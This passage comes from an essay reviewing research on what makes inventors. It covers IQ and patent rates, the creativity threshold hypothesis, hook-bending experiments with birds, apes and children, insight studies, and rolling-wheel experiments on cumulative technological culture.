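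The percentages also don't measure inventiveness alone. The analysis tried to predict which kind of achievement each person had, so part of the 7.6 per cent may come from spatially gifted children becoming engineers while verbally gifted ones became historians. An ability that leads people to work with machines will raise their number of patents even if it doesn't make them better at having new ideas. Still, the result gives some support to the view that general intelligence doesn't cover everything that makes someone an inventor. In this case the other ingredient is spatial ability, an ordinary mental ability that tests can measure and that is probably more useful for designing machines than for mathematics.

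### Whether more intelligence stops helping at 120

According to the *threshold hypothesis*, intelligence helps creativity only up to an IQ of about 120. If this is true of inventing, a machine far more intelligent than any human might invent no better than a fairly bright engineer.

Weiss, Steger and colleagues (2020), in *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence*, trace the threshold hypothesis to a misreading of the American psychologist J. P. Guilford. He thought that a high IQ was almost necessary for producing many varied ideas but not sufficient. If he was right, a graph of creativity against intelligence would show a triangle of points, because nobody with low intelligence would be highly creative, while people with high intelligence might or might not be. The threshold hypothesis instead implies that average creativity rises with IQ up to 120 and then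 levels off. Guilford and a colleague found triangles in most of their graphs but no such levelling off, and concluded that there was no threshold.

Most research since then has used tests of *divergent thinking*, the production of many different ideas. One example is the unusual-uses task that Jauk and colleagues gave to Austrian adults. Scores on these tests correlate modestly with intelligence. Chiang, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential*, cite an average correlation of 0.17 from an older meta-analysis and 0.25 from a newer one covering 34,610 people. The newer figure rises to 0.37 under certain conditions, including when people are told to be creative and their answers are scored for originality.

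Many studies that found a threshold split their participants at IQ 120 and calculated a correlation for each half. This method can produce a threshold where none exists, because people above 120 vary much less in IQ than people below it. If creativity rises with IQ in a straight line and the two correlate at 0.25 in the whole population, the correlation will be about 0.22 among people below 120 and only 0.10 among people above it. A study with 50 people in the upper group cannot distinguish 0.10 from zero.

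Weiss and colleagues examined the whole range of intelligence without the split, using three methods on two samples of 456 and 438 people. One method, segmented regression, fits two connected straight lines to the data and tests whether their slopes differ. They found no threshold in either sample by any method, and they recommend that psychologists abandon the idea of a threshold. They also describe an earlier study in which the supposed threshold was at an IQ of 85, 100 or 120, depending on how the researchers scored people's ideas. That study found no threshold for creative achievements.

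Chiang and colleagues applied segmented regression to a much larger group, 9,358 students aged 6 to 20 in an enrichment programme in Hong Kong, and estimated from the data where any bend fell. They found no bend at 120, and the best-fitting one was at about 102. Below that point, students named about one more use for an everyday object for every ten extra points of IQ. Above it, the increase slowed to about 0.3 of a use but did not stop. The evidence for the bend is weak, since the model with it fitted only slightly better than a straight line, and the students' average IQ was 120, so few of them were below 102. The researchers counted the ideas but did not assess their quality.

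Other researchers have tested Guilford's original claim with *necessary condition analysis*. This method draws a ceiling over the points on the graph and measures the empty area in the corner for low intelligence and high creativity. Some of these studies find an empty corner, which suggests that creativity requires a minimum level of intelligence. Weiss and colleagues object that the method ignores sampling error and is very sensitive to outliers. A single unusual person can fill the corner, and in a small sample it may be empty by chance. Even if there is such a minimum, it would not imply that more intelligence stops helping at 120.

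Patents are better evidence than unusual uses for a can, because a patent requires a specific design that somebody thought worth protecting. In the Finnish data, a score of 120 falls almost exactly at the boundary between the top tenth and the tenth below it. The patenting rate rises from 3.6 per cent among men with scores of about 119 to 125 to 4.9 per cent among men above 125, whereas it should be flat above 120 if the hypothesis held for inventing. The rise remains when Aghion and colleagues hold family background constant.

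The members of the American study were all far above 120 at the age of 13, and their SAT scores still helped to predict their patents and publications. Some of that may reflect the balance between a child's mathematical and verbal scores rather than their overall level. Lubinski and Benbow, who took over the study from Stanley, compared levels more directly and found that among children in the top 1 per cent for mathematics, those in the top quarter later earned patents at a higher rate than those in the bottom quarter. The evidence from patents therefore contradicts a threshold at 120, at least for the kinds of invention that people patent.

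### What patents leave out

Most patents are minor. Patent offices and applicants cite the earlier patents that a new one builds on, so economists often use citations as a rough measure of importance. The typical Finnish inventor's most cited patent received no citations in its first five years, and only about one inventor in ten had a patent with five or more. Aghion and colleagues found that intelligence mattered for important patents too. When they counted only this most cited tenth of inventors, a score in the top 5 per cent made at least as much difference, relative to how rare such inventors are, as it did for inventors in general.

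Filing also depends on a person's job. Under Finnish law, employees who invent something patentable must tell their employer, which can take over the rights in return for reasonable compensation. The firm's managers decide whether a patent is worth the expense. An engineer in a large company's research department may be named on several patents, while a farmer who improves a harvester for his own use is named on none. About 60 per cent of the Finnish inventors had a master's degree or doctorate in science or engineering, compared with under 6 per cent of other men. Intelligence may therefore affect patenting partly by influencing who gets hired to invent.

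Such conditions can matter a great deal, as the gap between men and women illustrates. In the data for the revision, 1.2 per cent of men and 0.15 per cent of women were inventors. Men and women have similar average scores on general intelligence tests, so most of this eightfold gap must have other causes, such as differences in who studies engineering and who gets a research job.

A patent is also a poor record of who had the idea. The median application in the Finnish data lists two inventors, and one lists 14. An application doesn't show whether the second person solved the main problem or only built the prototype, or how much they both took from colleagues and earlier designs.

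## Making a hook: crows, apes and young children

Psychologists can see for certain who has had an idea by giving one individual a problem and some material and watching what it does. A widely used example is the *hook task*, in which a small bucket with a handle, holding food or a sticker, stands at the bottom of a vertical tube too deep to reach into. A straight piece of wire or a pipe cleaner lies beside the tube. To get the bucket out, the subject has to bend one end into a hook and catch the handle.

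Animals and small children can attempt to make a hook, so the task allows comparisons that IQ tests don't. Most four-year-olds don't make the hook, although some birds do. This is surprising if inventive ability is the same thing as general intelligence, because a four-year-old can talk, count and follow a story.

### Betty and the wild crows

*Shaping of Hooks in New Caledonian Crows* (Weir, Chappell and Kacelnik, 2002) describes how the task began by accident. The researchers were offering two captive crows a choice between a hooked wire and a straight one. On the fifth trial the male took the hooked wire away, and the female, Betty, bent the straight one and used it to lift out the bucket of food. The researchers then supplied only straight wire. In the ten trials where a bird got the food, Betty succeeded nine times by bending the wire, and the male succeeded once with a straight wire.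 He never bent one.

Betty had never seen anyone bend wire, and her only experience of pliable material was an hour with pipe cleaners a year earlier. She had used ready-made wire hooks, though, so she didn't have to discover that a hook would work. In all but one case, she tried the straight wire before bending it. A bird that fully understood why the hook worked would have had no reason to do this, although each attempt lasted only about 15 seconds, so she lost little by trying.

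Fourteen years later Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues (2016), in *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows*, offered a simpler explanation for Betty's wire bending. They watched 18 wild-caught crows make 85 hooked tools from forked twigs. A crow carves the hook from the joint where the twig met the stem, without needing to bend anything. But 10 of the 18 also bent the shaft, apparently to curve it more. Most held the stick underfoot and pulled with the bill, and one wedged sticks upright in a hole and pulled them sideways, as Betty had done with her wire. The twigs are springy, so a crow has to bend them hard to change their shape, and the same movement puts a sharp bend in garden wire.

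Betty had spent her early life in the wild, so she may have been bending the wire as crows of her species often bend sticks. Rutz and colleagues point out that the original experiment had no control task in which a straight wire would have worked. If Betty had bent the wire there too, habit would explain her hooks. They don't claim to have shown that she understood nothing, and in a later experiment she learned to straighten U-shaped metal strips as well as to bend straight ones. Even on the sceptical account, she got a useful result by applying an old movement to a new material, which is still an invention of a sort, though a smaller one than it seemed in 2002.

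### Rooks, cockatoos and orangutans

Researchers have since tried the task on species that don't make hooks in the wild.

| | Made a hook | First success | Experience with ready-made hooks | Related habits in the wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Caledonian crows | 1 of 2 | When the male took the hooked wire | Yes | Carve hooked sticks and bend them |
| Rooks | 4 of 4 | Three on the first trial, one on the fourth | Yes | No known tool use, but build nests of twigs |
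| Goffin's cockatoos | 3 of 13 | None on the first trial | Two of the three | Almost none |
| Orangutans | 4 of 6 | Two on the first trial | Two of the four | Use sticks, but don't make hooks |

Bird and Emery (2009), in *Insightful problem solving and creative tool modification by captive nontool-using rooks*, attribute the rooks' success to insight. In a letter to the journal, a group led by Lind suggested that the birds might instead have learned through shaping, in which an animal is rewarded for behaviour closer and closer to the solution. Bird and Emery replied that shaping alone can't account for something as new as making a hook (quoted in Bownds, 2009, *Insightful problem solving in birds*). Rutz and colleagues consider the rooks a more convincing case than Betty, because rooks don't seem to have a habit of bending tools. But they add that nobody has checked whether rooks bend twigs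 when they build nests.

Goffin's cockatoos, a species of parrot, nest in existing tree holes and hardly ever use tools in the wild, so neither nest-building nor regular tool use can explain their hooks. Laumer, Bugnyar and colleagues tested 13 of them in *Can hook-bending be let off the hook?* (2017). One bird, Moneypenny, had never handled a hook but began making them in her ninth session and did so reliably from her sixteenth. This is good evidence that a bird can come up with the hook without an inherited routine, but she had hours to try things, so it is poor evidence of sudden insight.

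The orangutans were faster. Laumer, Call and colleagues (2018), in *Spontaneous innovation of hook-bending and unbending in orangutans*, report that a female called Pini got the bucket out after 1 minute 44 seconds. Another, Padana, who had no experience with hooks, took 5 minutes 15 seconds. Both had watched a researcher wrap wire round a pen, so they had seen that bent wire keeps its shape. When the researchers fixed the bucket down with Velcro, shallow hooks slipped off the handle, and both apes responded by bending the wire more sharply. Padana's average angle fell from 111 degrees to 86 and Pini's from 137 to 69. Pini needed seven or eight trials to get this right, so she probably learned part of it from her failures.

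### Why four-year-olds fail

Beck, Apperly and colleagues (2011), in *Making tools isn't child's play*, found that three- to five-year-olds given the task consistently failed to invent the hook. According to a review by Rawlings (2022), fewer than a tenth of British children under five made one, about half of seven- and eight-year-olds got the bucket out, and almost a third of 11-year-olds still failed. Yet nearly all children, including three-year-olds, made a hook at once after watching an adult bend a pipe cleaner. They worked out how to use it without being shown.

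The demonstration shows that the children have the dexterity to make a hook. Further experiments rule out other simple explanations. Most children of four or more choose a hooked tool over a straight one, so they know that a hook would work. Letting them bend a pipe cleaner round a pen beforehand, which shows them that it bends and stays bent, makes little difference. Young children also have trouble straightening a folded pipe cleaner to push a ball out of a tube, so the difficulty is not specific to hooks.

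Children who grow up with shop-bought toys might have had little need to make tools. Mark Nielsen and colleagues tested this in 2014 with Bushman children in southern Africa, who have fewer ready-made tools and more reason to make their own. These children succeeded at a similar rate.

One suggestion is that the hook task is an *ill-structured problem*. The child knows the starting point (a straight pipe cleaner) and the goal (the bucket outside the tube), but nothing in the situation indicates the steps in between. To succeed, she has to combine two facts she already knows, that hooks lift handles and that pipe cleaners bend, without being reminded of either. If this is right, causal understanding of each part isn't enough for invention.

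*Individual differences in children's innovative problem-solving are not predicted by divergent thinking or executive functions* reports that children who thought of more uses for objects, or who had better working memory or self-control, were no more likely to make the hook. Children with larger vocabularies were more likely to succeed, and psychologists often use vocabulary as a rough measure of children's general intelligence. A single pass-or-fail task is too crude to detect weak relationships, so the negative findings are less informative than the positive one.

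### Whether the birds and children show two separate abilities

Neuropsychologists look for *double dissociations*, pairs of opposite cases. If one patient can understand speech but not produce it, production may just be harder. If a second patient can produce speech but not understand it, difficulty can't explain both cases, and the two abilities probably depend on at least partly different processes. Crows and young children look like such a pair, because crows invent a hook despite having little general ability, while children don't invent one despite having a great deal.

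The comparison is much less fair than it looks. Betty and the rooks had already used ready-made hooks in the same apparatus, and most of the children had not. Laumer and colleagues note in the orangutan paper that most four- and five-year-olds made their own hook when researchers let them use a ready-made one first. Children also typically had only one minute, whereas the orangutans had 15. Under the one-minute limit, Pini's and Padana's first attempts would both have counted as failures.

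Selection exaggerates the difference further. Betty became famous for making a hook, which her companion never did despite having the same wire and being able to watch her. Roughly one in twenty children under five also makes the hook unaided, so comparing Betty with the average four-year-old means comparing an exceptional bird with an ordinary child. This objection is weaker for the rooks, since all four succeeded, but four hand-raised birds are still a very small sample.

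The claim that the birds lack general ability also needs evidence, which so far comes from studies of their species rather than of the individuals that made hooks. In *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues (2020) argue that New Caledonian crows are excellent with tools but unremarkable in most other ways. They do no better than other members of the crow family at dropping stones into water to raise a floating reward, and they solve fewer string-pulling problems than ravens. They don't seem to learn especially well from other birds or to understand cooperation. This pattern suggests a specialised skill with tools. However, Bräuer and colleagues admit that the evidence is limited, and one experiment they describe found that these crows beat carrion crows on physical problems that involved no tools.

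A single task also can't measure inventive ability. Laumer and colleagues gave their cockatoos the reverse problem, in which a bird had to straighten a bent wire to push food out of a horizontal tube. Of the 13 birds, three made a hook and four straightened the wire, but only one, Fini, did both. If the two skills were unrelated, we would expect about 0.9 birds (3 × 4 / 13) to do both, which is close to the one observed. A sample this small can't rule out a moderate relationship, but the result gives no reason to call the successful hook-makers good inventors in general.

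So the double dissociation fails as it stands. The birds show that an animal without language or anything like a child's knowledge can invent a simple tool, which is evidence that invention doesn't always require human-level general intelligence. The evidence from the children is stronger, because the same child who fails to invent the hook makes it easily a minute later, which shows that knowing how to make something is different from thinking of making it. But that doesn't separate inventing from general intelligence, since thinking of the right thing to do in an unfamiliar situation is a large part of what people mean by intelligence.

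### Köhler's apes and the origin of insight

The idea that invention depends on a special power of insight owes much to the German psychologist Wolfgang Köhler, who studied chimpanzees on Tenerife during the First World War and described them in *The Mentality of Apes* (1925), the English version of a 1917 work. In one experiment he hung a banana from the ceiling and left a wooden box on the floor some distance away. All six young apes jumped for the fruit and missed. One of them, Sultan, gave up and paced about, then stopped in front of the box, pushed it towards the banana, climbed on it and jumped again. He had the fruit a few seconds after he stopped pacing. Köhler thought that Sultan had seen how he could use the box to reach the banana, rather than stumbling on the answer through trial and error.

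Some of Köhler's other observations fit this account less well. Sultan spent over an hour failing to reach a banana outside his cage with either of two hollow sticks. He gave up, played with the sticks, happened to hold them end to end, and pushed one into the other. He then ran to the bars and used the long stick to pull in the fruit. He saw at once how to use the double stick, but he had made it by accident. When the apes later learned to stack boxes, they had the idea of building upwards, but their towers were so unsteady that Köhler concluded they understood almost nothing about balance.

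Robert Epstein and colleagues showed in 1984 that a sudden solution can depend heavily on earlier learning. They trained pigeons to push a box towards a spot on the floor and, separately, to climb on a fixed box and peck a toy banana. They then hung the banana out of reach and put the box elsewhere. The pigeons looked back and forth between the two for a while, then pushed the box under the banana, climbed up and pecked it. Pigeons that had not learned to push a box towards a target failed. Someone who saw only the test might have credited the successful birds with insight, as readers of the 2002 paper did with Betty.

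Researchers still disagree about whether such a performance counts as insight. *How Insightful Is 'Insight'?* quotes a widely used definition that requires only a sudden new response without trial and error, but notes that more recent definitions also require causal knowledge or a mental model. *The irreconcilability of insight* lists many definitions, including one from researchers who study capuchin monkeys, who explain insight as the spontaneous joining of behaviours the animal already has. The pigeons had insight by that definition, which requires no special faculty.

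### Sudden solutions and ordinary reasoning

People can report what solving a problem feels like. In *Intuition in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving* (1987), Janet Metcalfe and David Wiebe asked volunteers to rate every 15 seconds how close they felt to a solution, on a scale from cold to hot. Some of the problems were algebra. Others were insight puzzles, such as how a prisoner escapes from a tower with a rope half as long as he needs, by dividing it in two and tying the pieces together. (He splits it lengthwise.)

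People solving algebra problems felt they were getting steadily closer to the answer as they worked, but with insight puzzles they felt about as far from it shortly before finding it as they had at the start. They could also predict fairly well which algebra problems they would solve, but not which insight puzzles.

These differences are real, but they concern what people notice about their own thinking. A search through memory might happen in small unconscious steps and feel sudden only because people become aware of the result all at once. If insight were a separate faculty, people who are good at insight puzzles should often be mediocre at ordinary reasoning, and vice versa.

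In *Much Ado About Aha!* (2018), Adam Chuderski and Jan Jastrzębski gave 318 adults 40 insight problems, four tests of reasoning, and 13 tests of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Using several tests of each ability let them correct for the error in any single test when they estimated how closely the abilities are related. Insight and reasoning shared about 85 per cent of their variance, a correlation of roughly 0.92. Working memory alone accounted for about half of the differences in insight.

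They also asked people whether each answer had come as a sudden insight. Working memory was as strongly related to solving problems with an "aha" as to solving them without one. The relationship was linear across the range of ability, so there was no level above which more working memory stopped helping.

This is strong evidence against insight as a separate faculty, at least for puzzles. The same people are good at both kinds of problem, whether or not the solution feels sudden. The thinking itself might still differ, since one general ability could support several ways of reaching an answer. Inventing also differs from solving puzzles because someone who attempts the rope puzzle knows that it has a short solution and that she already has all the information she needs, while an inventor may work for years on a problem that has no solution.

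### A general factor across primate species

Another way to study invention in animals is to count how often scientists have seen it. Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, searched more than 4,000 articles for reports of innovation, tool use, learning from others, and extracting hidden food, such as insects in bark. They took counts of deception from an existing list. They corrected the totals for how much each species had been studied, and excluded most reports that fit two categories, such as a new use of a tool.

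Across the 62 species, all ten correlations among the five measures were positive, ranging from 0.51 to 0.74. In a principal components analysis, a method related to Spearman's, one component accounted for 65 per cent of the variance.

| Measure | Loading on the common component |
|---|---|
| Tool use | 0.88 |
| Extracting hidden food | 0.84 |
| Learning from others | 0.82 |
| Innovation | 0.75 |
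| Deception | 0.74 |

Species that innovate more therefore tend to use more tools and to learn more from one another. The pattern held when the researchers left out the great apes, whose observers may be readier to see intelligence. It was weaker but still present when they accounted for related species inheriting similar traits, with innovation loading at 0.66. Species with high scores also did better in laboratory tests of cognition, with a correlation of about 0.6. These results count against the idea that innovation evolved separately from other abilities.

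The evidence on tool use is thinner than the number of species suggests. According to *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission in birds, non-human primates, and fossil hominins*, chimpanzees, orangutans and capuchin monkeys supplied 96 per cent of the recorded cases in an earlier version of the data. Most species added almost nothing to this measure except a low score.

A factor across species also doesn't show that one mechanism produces invention in an individual. Rich countries have more dentists and more airline pilots per head than poor ones because both professions depend on wealth, but becoming a dentist doesn't make anyone more likely to become a pilot. Similarly, a species with a large brain might have separate mechanisms for tools and social learning that both grew as the brain did. The data contain only each species' total for each behaviour, so they don't show whether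 the chimpanzee that invents a technique is also the one that learns fastest from others. Reader and colleagues themselves caution that they can't rule out separate mechanisms that evolved together.

To find out, researchers have to compare individuals of the same species, as *General Intelligence in Another Primate* argues. It reports that cotton-top tamarins (small South American monkeys) that did well on one of 11 laboratory tasks tended to do well on the others. Another study found the same for chimpanzees on five tasks. So individual animals probably differ in something like general ability. But scores on laboratory tasks can't show by themselves whether the ablest animals are also the ones that invent new techniques in the wild.

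## The rolling-wheel experiment: can technology improve without understanding?

Primate species that innovate more also tend to learn more from one another. Humans combine the two abilities to much greater effect, because each generation starts with the previous generation's tools and improves some of them. If most technology comes from this cumulative culture, individual inventors may need much less understanding than one would guess from their products.

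Researchers have tested this by asking chains of volunteers to speed up a wheel that rolls down a sloping track. Three teams have run the experiment, and each drew a different conclusion.

### Bows, kayaks and starving explorers

People live in more kinds of habitat than any other species, thanks to specialised tools such as kayaks in the Arctic and fishing weirs in the Amazon. According to Arizona State University's *Can technology improve even though people don’t understand what they are doing?* (2019), most scholars attribute this to intelligence. In this *cognitive niche* view, people can design the tools they need because they reason about causes better than other animals do.

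The anthropologists Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich defend a rival view, the *cultural niche*. They argue that even a simple tool has too many interacting features for anyone to work out the best design. In *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*, Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex give the example of a bowyer who adjusts the string to make arrows fly faster but also increases the vibration, making the bow worse overall. On the cultural niche view, nobody has to foresee such effects. Young hunters copy the bow of whoever shoots best. Some copies differ slightly, by accident or because the maker had a hunch, and the next generation copies the better ones. After enough generations the bow is excellent, though its makers may not understand why.

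Henrich supports this argument with the fate of lost European explorers. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of supplies at Cooper Creek in central Australia, where Aboriginal people found plenty to eat. The two men lived largely on nardoo, a fern that is harmful unless properly prepared, and both died. They were presumably as intelligent as the local people, and their lives were at stake, but they couldn't work out in a few weeks what the local people had learned from their elders.

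The story shows that intelligence is a poor substitute for inherited knowledge, but it doesn't show how that knowledge arose. Interviews with bowyers among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, don't show this either. According to Saral and colleagues, the bowyers have a limited understanding of what makes a bow efficient, but they may be copying someone who did understand it. To find out whether a technology can improve without understanding, researchers have to watch it while it improves.

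### How the wheel works

Maxime Derex, Boyd and two other colleagues ran the first version of the experiment at the Catholic University of Lille in France and published it in 2019. Their wheel had four spokes at right angles, with a weight of about 100 grams on each. Each weight had 12 possible positions, so there were 20,736 (12⁴) possible wheels. Participants chose the positions on a computer. An experimenter then adjusted the real wheel and let it roll one metre down the track.

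Two variables determine how fast the wheel travels. One is its *moment of inertia*, which measures how hard it is to set spinning:

I = I₀ + m(d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + d₄²)

Here I₀ is the contribution of the wheel without its weights, m is the mass of one weight, and each d is a weight's distance from the axle. Because the distances are squared, sliding one weight from the innermost position (6.5 cm) to the outermost (about 37 cm) multiplies its contribution by about 33. A wheel with its weights close to the axle is therefore faster, other things being equal.

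The other variable is the position of the centre of mass. At the start, the spokes point up, down, forwards and backwards. If the top and front weights are farther out than the other two, the wheel is top-heavy and tips forwards, so gravity gives it a better start. But moving any weight outwards raises the moment of inertia, so the best design is a compromise. In Saral and colleagues' computer version, the fastest wheel had its top weight in position 5, its front weight in position 3 and the other two in position 1, next to the axle.

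The Lille team chose this task because few people understand how wheels move, even after studying physics at school. The task is also much simpler than designing a bow, since it involves only two physical variables. If people could improve the wheel without understanding those two, they could presumably improve a bow without understanding the dozen variables that affect it.

### Faster wheels, same understanding

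In the main treatment, 70 students formed 14 chains of five. Each student had five trials and could see the previous student's last two wheels and their speeds. Students earned money for their own wheels and for the next student's, so they had a reason to pass on good designs. After their trials, they predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. The wheels differed in moment of inertia in five pairs and in centre of mass in the other five.

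On their last trial, students in the first generation produced wheels with an average speed of 123.6 metres per hour, or about 29 seconds for the one-metre track. By the fifth generation the average was 145.7 metres per hour, or just under 25 seconds. The fastest possible wheel travelled at about 154 metres per hour, so the chains had closed roughly 70 per cent of the gap. The average score for understanding was 4.6 out of 10 in the first generation and 4.5 in the fifth. Someone guessing at random among the three possible answers ("wheel 1", "wheel 2" and "no difference") would have scored 3.3.

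Technology therefore improved while measured understanding did not change. But the measurement was not very precise. The margin of error allowed for a rise of up to a quarter of a point per generation, which would add up to one extra correct answer in ten by the end of the chain.

In a second treatment, another 70 students could also pass on a written theory of up to 340 characters, beginning "The wheel covers the distance faster when". Speed rose at about the same rate as in the first treatment. Of the 56 theories that students inherited, 15 were about inertia, 17 were about the centre of mass, only six covered both, and 18 were irrelevant.

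Inheriting a theory changed what students tried. Those who had read that the weights should be close to the axle built compact, balanced wheels and rarely discovered what an off-centre wheel could do. In the test, they did better than other students on inertia and worse on the centre of mass. Students who inherited a theory about the centre of mass showed the opposite pattern. The Lille team found the same patterns among students in the first treatment who had happened to build only balanced or only unbalanced wheels, so the theories probably did harm by limiting which wheels students tried. With two variables, students' better understanding of one made up for their worse understanding of the other. In a technology with many variables, a half-true theory might do more harm than good.

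The Lille team presented these results as evidence that improvement doesn't require causal understanding, but strictly they show only that it doesn't require *growing* understanding. The students scored above chance from the start and, as the researchers note, didn't search at random. Most of their wheels had a centre of mass at the axle or in the upper front quarter, the useful part of the range. An average student's vague but correct sense of how wheels behave could have contributed to the improvement in every generation, without any student understanding more than the last.

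### Lyon and Gothenburg repeat the experiment

The Lille paper was unwelcome news to a group in Lyon, led by the psychologist François Osiurak, who were writing an article on the importance of understanding in technology. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, the group later described noticing that "no difference" was never the correct answer in the test. If students assumed that each answer was correct equally often, they might have chosen it a third of the time and lost those points.

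The Lyon team rebuilt the wheel with a steel axle instead of a wooden one and wrote longer tests without the "no difference" option. They also added a control group who took the test without ever using the wheel. This time, understanding rose along with speed. The Gothenburg column in the table describes a third version, from Sweden.

| | Lille (2019) | Lyon (2021) | Gothenburg (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
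| Test of understanding | 10 pairs of wheels | Two tests of 24 questions with four options | 10 pairs of wheels, and a score for written theories |
| "No difference" as an option | Yes | No | No |
| Money for fast wheels | Yes | No | No |
| Fastest possible wheel | 154 m/h | 230 m/h | 210 m/h |
| Speed over the generations | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| Understanding over the generations | No change | Rose | Slight rise on the pairs; theories improved up to the fourth generation |

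The "no difference" option probably isn't the whole explanation. If students wasted a third of their answers on it in every generation, any rise in understanding would look a third smaller but would still appear. The longer tests may matter more, since a score out of ten is a crude measure. The new axle also made the wheel much faster, which may have made the effect of each change easier to see.

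Even if understanding rises, it may be a result of the improvement rather than its cause. Someone late in a chain inherits two fast wheels and can see what they have in common. In the Lyon study, people who worked on the wheel without information from others also came to understand it better, whereas those who never used it understood less. So practice with the wheel teaches people something about it, but that doesn't show they needed the knowledge to make it faster.

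Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues (2022), in *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, argued that understanding does contribute to improvement. They gave participants only partial or degraded information about the previous person's wheels, so that nobody could just copy them. Speed and understanding still rose over the generations, and the wheels became more alike. The researchers proposed that people used reasoning to fill in what was missing and so converged on the best design. This is plausible for real crafts, where an apprentice rarely sees every step. But people who searched by trial and error would also end up with similar wheels, because only a few designs are very fast.

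Högberg, Lombard and colleagues ran the third version with 90 people at the University of Gothenburg (*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, 2024). Everyone could inherit and pass on theories. Some participants also had to explain their reasoning aloud, and others passed on their two best wheels instead of their last two, but neither change made a clear difference. The speed of the wheels people built was related to the quality of their written theories, but not to their scores on the pairs of wheels.

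Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test was flawed because participants practised building wheels but were tested on comparing them. Their own measure also has a problem, because a participant who inherits a good theory can copy it, perhaps with a small improvement. Better theories late in the chain may therefore reflect improvements accumulated in the text rather than better understanding in any one person. The theories also got worse in the fifth generation, where people knew that nobody would read them. Högberg and colleagues attribute this to a lack of motivation and left that generation out of their main analysis of the theories.

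Their broader criticism is that the task records only behaviour and can't reveal what goes on in people's minds. Participants moved sliders on a screen, and some didn't notice at first that there was a real wheel in front of them. A hunter who makes a bow, by contrast, has handled wood since childhood and will go hungry if the bow is bad. The participants also didn't invent the wheel, since the researchers supplied the design and let them adjust only four settings. The experiment tests how people improve an existing thing, which is a large part of invention but not all of it.

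### Removing the causes

The three teams looked for a connection between understanding and speed, but none controlled how much reasoning people could do. Saral and colleagues directly varied the opportunity to reason in two experiments with a total of 900 people.

One group in each experiment adjusted a digital wheel and watched it roll. Another group had four unlabelled sliders and saw only their earnings, which the same physics determined. For the last group, the computer shuffled the earnings at random among all the possible settings, so participants had no pattern to understand and could not use the earnings from one setting to predict those from another. As in Lille, participants worked in chains of five with five trials each.

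Earnings rose over the generations in all three groups. In the first experiment, the average payoff grew by about 1.3 pence per generation where nothing could be understood, 1.6 pence with meaningful sliders and 1.2 pence with the visible wheel. Groups with a causal structure earned about 11 pence more per trial than the group without one, but much of this was luck, because people like symmetrical settings and a symmetrical wheel always rolls. The second experiment removed this advantage by making the weights unequal and rewarding the slowest wheel that still reached the end. A causal structure now added about 4 pence, with most of the benefit coming in the first three generations.

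The group with shuffled earnings is the clearest evidence that a technology can improve without understanding. Its members could only try settings and keep the good ones. On average, the best of n random tries is better than n/(n + 1) of all settings, which is about 83 per cent for five tries and 96 per cent for 25. But this kind of evidence has a weakness, because by the same calculation one person with 25 tries would do just as well as a chain of five people with five tries each. The Lille study did not make that comparison.

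The results may even exaggerate the role of reasoning. When physics determines the earnings, settings close to a good one are usually good too, so a person can improve by making small changes and keeping those that help, without thinking about inertia or even about causes. Shuffling the earnings makes this kind of search useless as well, so the 4 pence may come partly from trial and error.

### Technical reasoning and g

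The Lyon group explains human technology through what it calls technical reasoning. Osiurak and Reynaud (2020), in *The elephant in the room*, define this as the ability to reason about the physical properties of objects. A person who has cut a tomato with a knife knows, without being able to put it into words, that something sharp and hard will cut something softer. To cut a board, she applies the same principle, looks for a tool sharp and hard enough to cut wood, and imagines its motion before she starts. If the cut goes wrong, she reasons again and changes the angle or the tool.

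Boyd, Richerson and Henrich wrote that no individual is clever enough to acquire everything needed to survive in a single habitat. Osiurak and Reynaud reply that everyone can acquire each piece of it, and argue that a learner without this ability couldn't use even the richest tradition. In their view, people use the same reasoning to copy a technique as to improve it. This fits the finding that small children who can't invent a hook understand one as soon as an adult makes it, but their account doesn't explain why the children don't think of it themselves.

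If technical reasoning is a separate ability, it is a good candidate for what inventors have besides general intelligence. Osiurak and Reynaud claim that it is separate from *fluid cognition*, an ability closely related to g that people use to solve unfamiliar logical problems such as Raven's matrices. They cite an experiment in which the two could be distinguished in people's behaviour. They locate fluid cognition in the prefrontal cortex and technical reasoning in the left inferior parietal lobe, above and behind the ear, especially in a small region called area PF.

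There is good neurological evidence that knowing how objects work physically is distinct from knowing their usual functions. Patients with semantic dementia, a disease of the temporal lobes, may forget what familiar tools are for but still use them fairly well, and other patients show the reverse. This doesn't show that technical reasoning is separate from g, because knowing what a corkscrew is for isn't general intelligence either. The contrast between parietal and prefrontal areas is also less clear than it sounds, since brain scans of people solving reasoning tests usually show activity in both.

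Bluet, Reynaud and colleagues (2025), in *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others make or teach*, used brain scans to test a prediction of the theory. Participants watched videos in which someone made a tool, taught how to make it, or only showed it at three stages of completion, leaving viewers to infer the steps in between. The researchers expected area PF to be active in all three cases. It was active when people watched making or teaching, but not when they had to infer the steps.

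The missing result matters because working out for yourself how somebody made an object is the task most like inventing. Bluet and colleagues suspect their videos didn't really prompt viewers to do this, because each stage lasted only a few seconds and people in a scanner couldn't take the object apart. Their explanation is reasonable, but it means the study provides evidence about watching toolmakers rather than about inventing.

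The experiments by Saral and colleagues count against a separate ability for reasoning about physical objects. If people had such an ability, those who saw a wheel should have done better than those who saw four abstract sliders with the same mathematics behind them, but the two groups earned about the same in both experiments. In the first experiment, more people who saw the wheel began with top-heavy, forward-leaning settings. Their intuitions about physics thus guided their search but did not make it more successful, at least on this task.

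A better test would give the same people several tasks for technical reasoning and several for general reasoning, as Chuderski and Jastrzębski did for insight. The two abilities are unlikely to be completely independent, because g correlates strongly with other mental tests. But the findings on spatial ability among gifted children suggest that part of technical reasoning could still be distinct.

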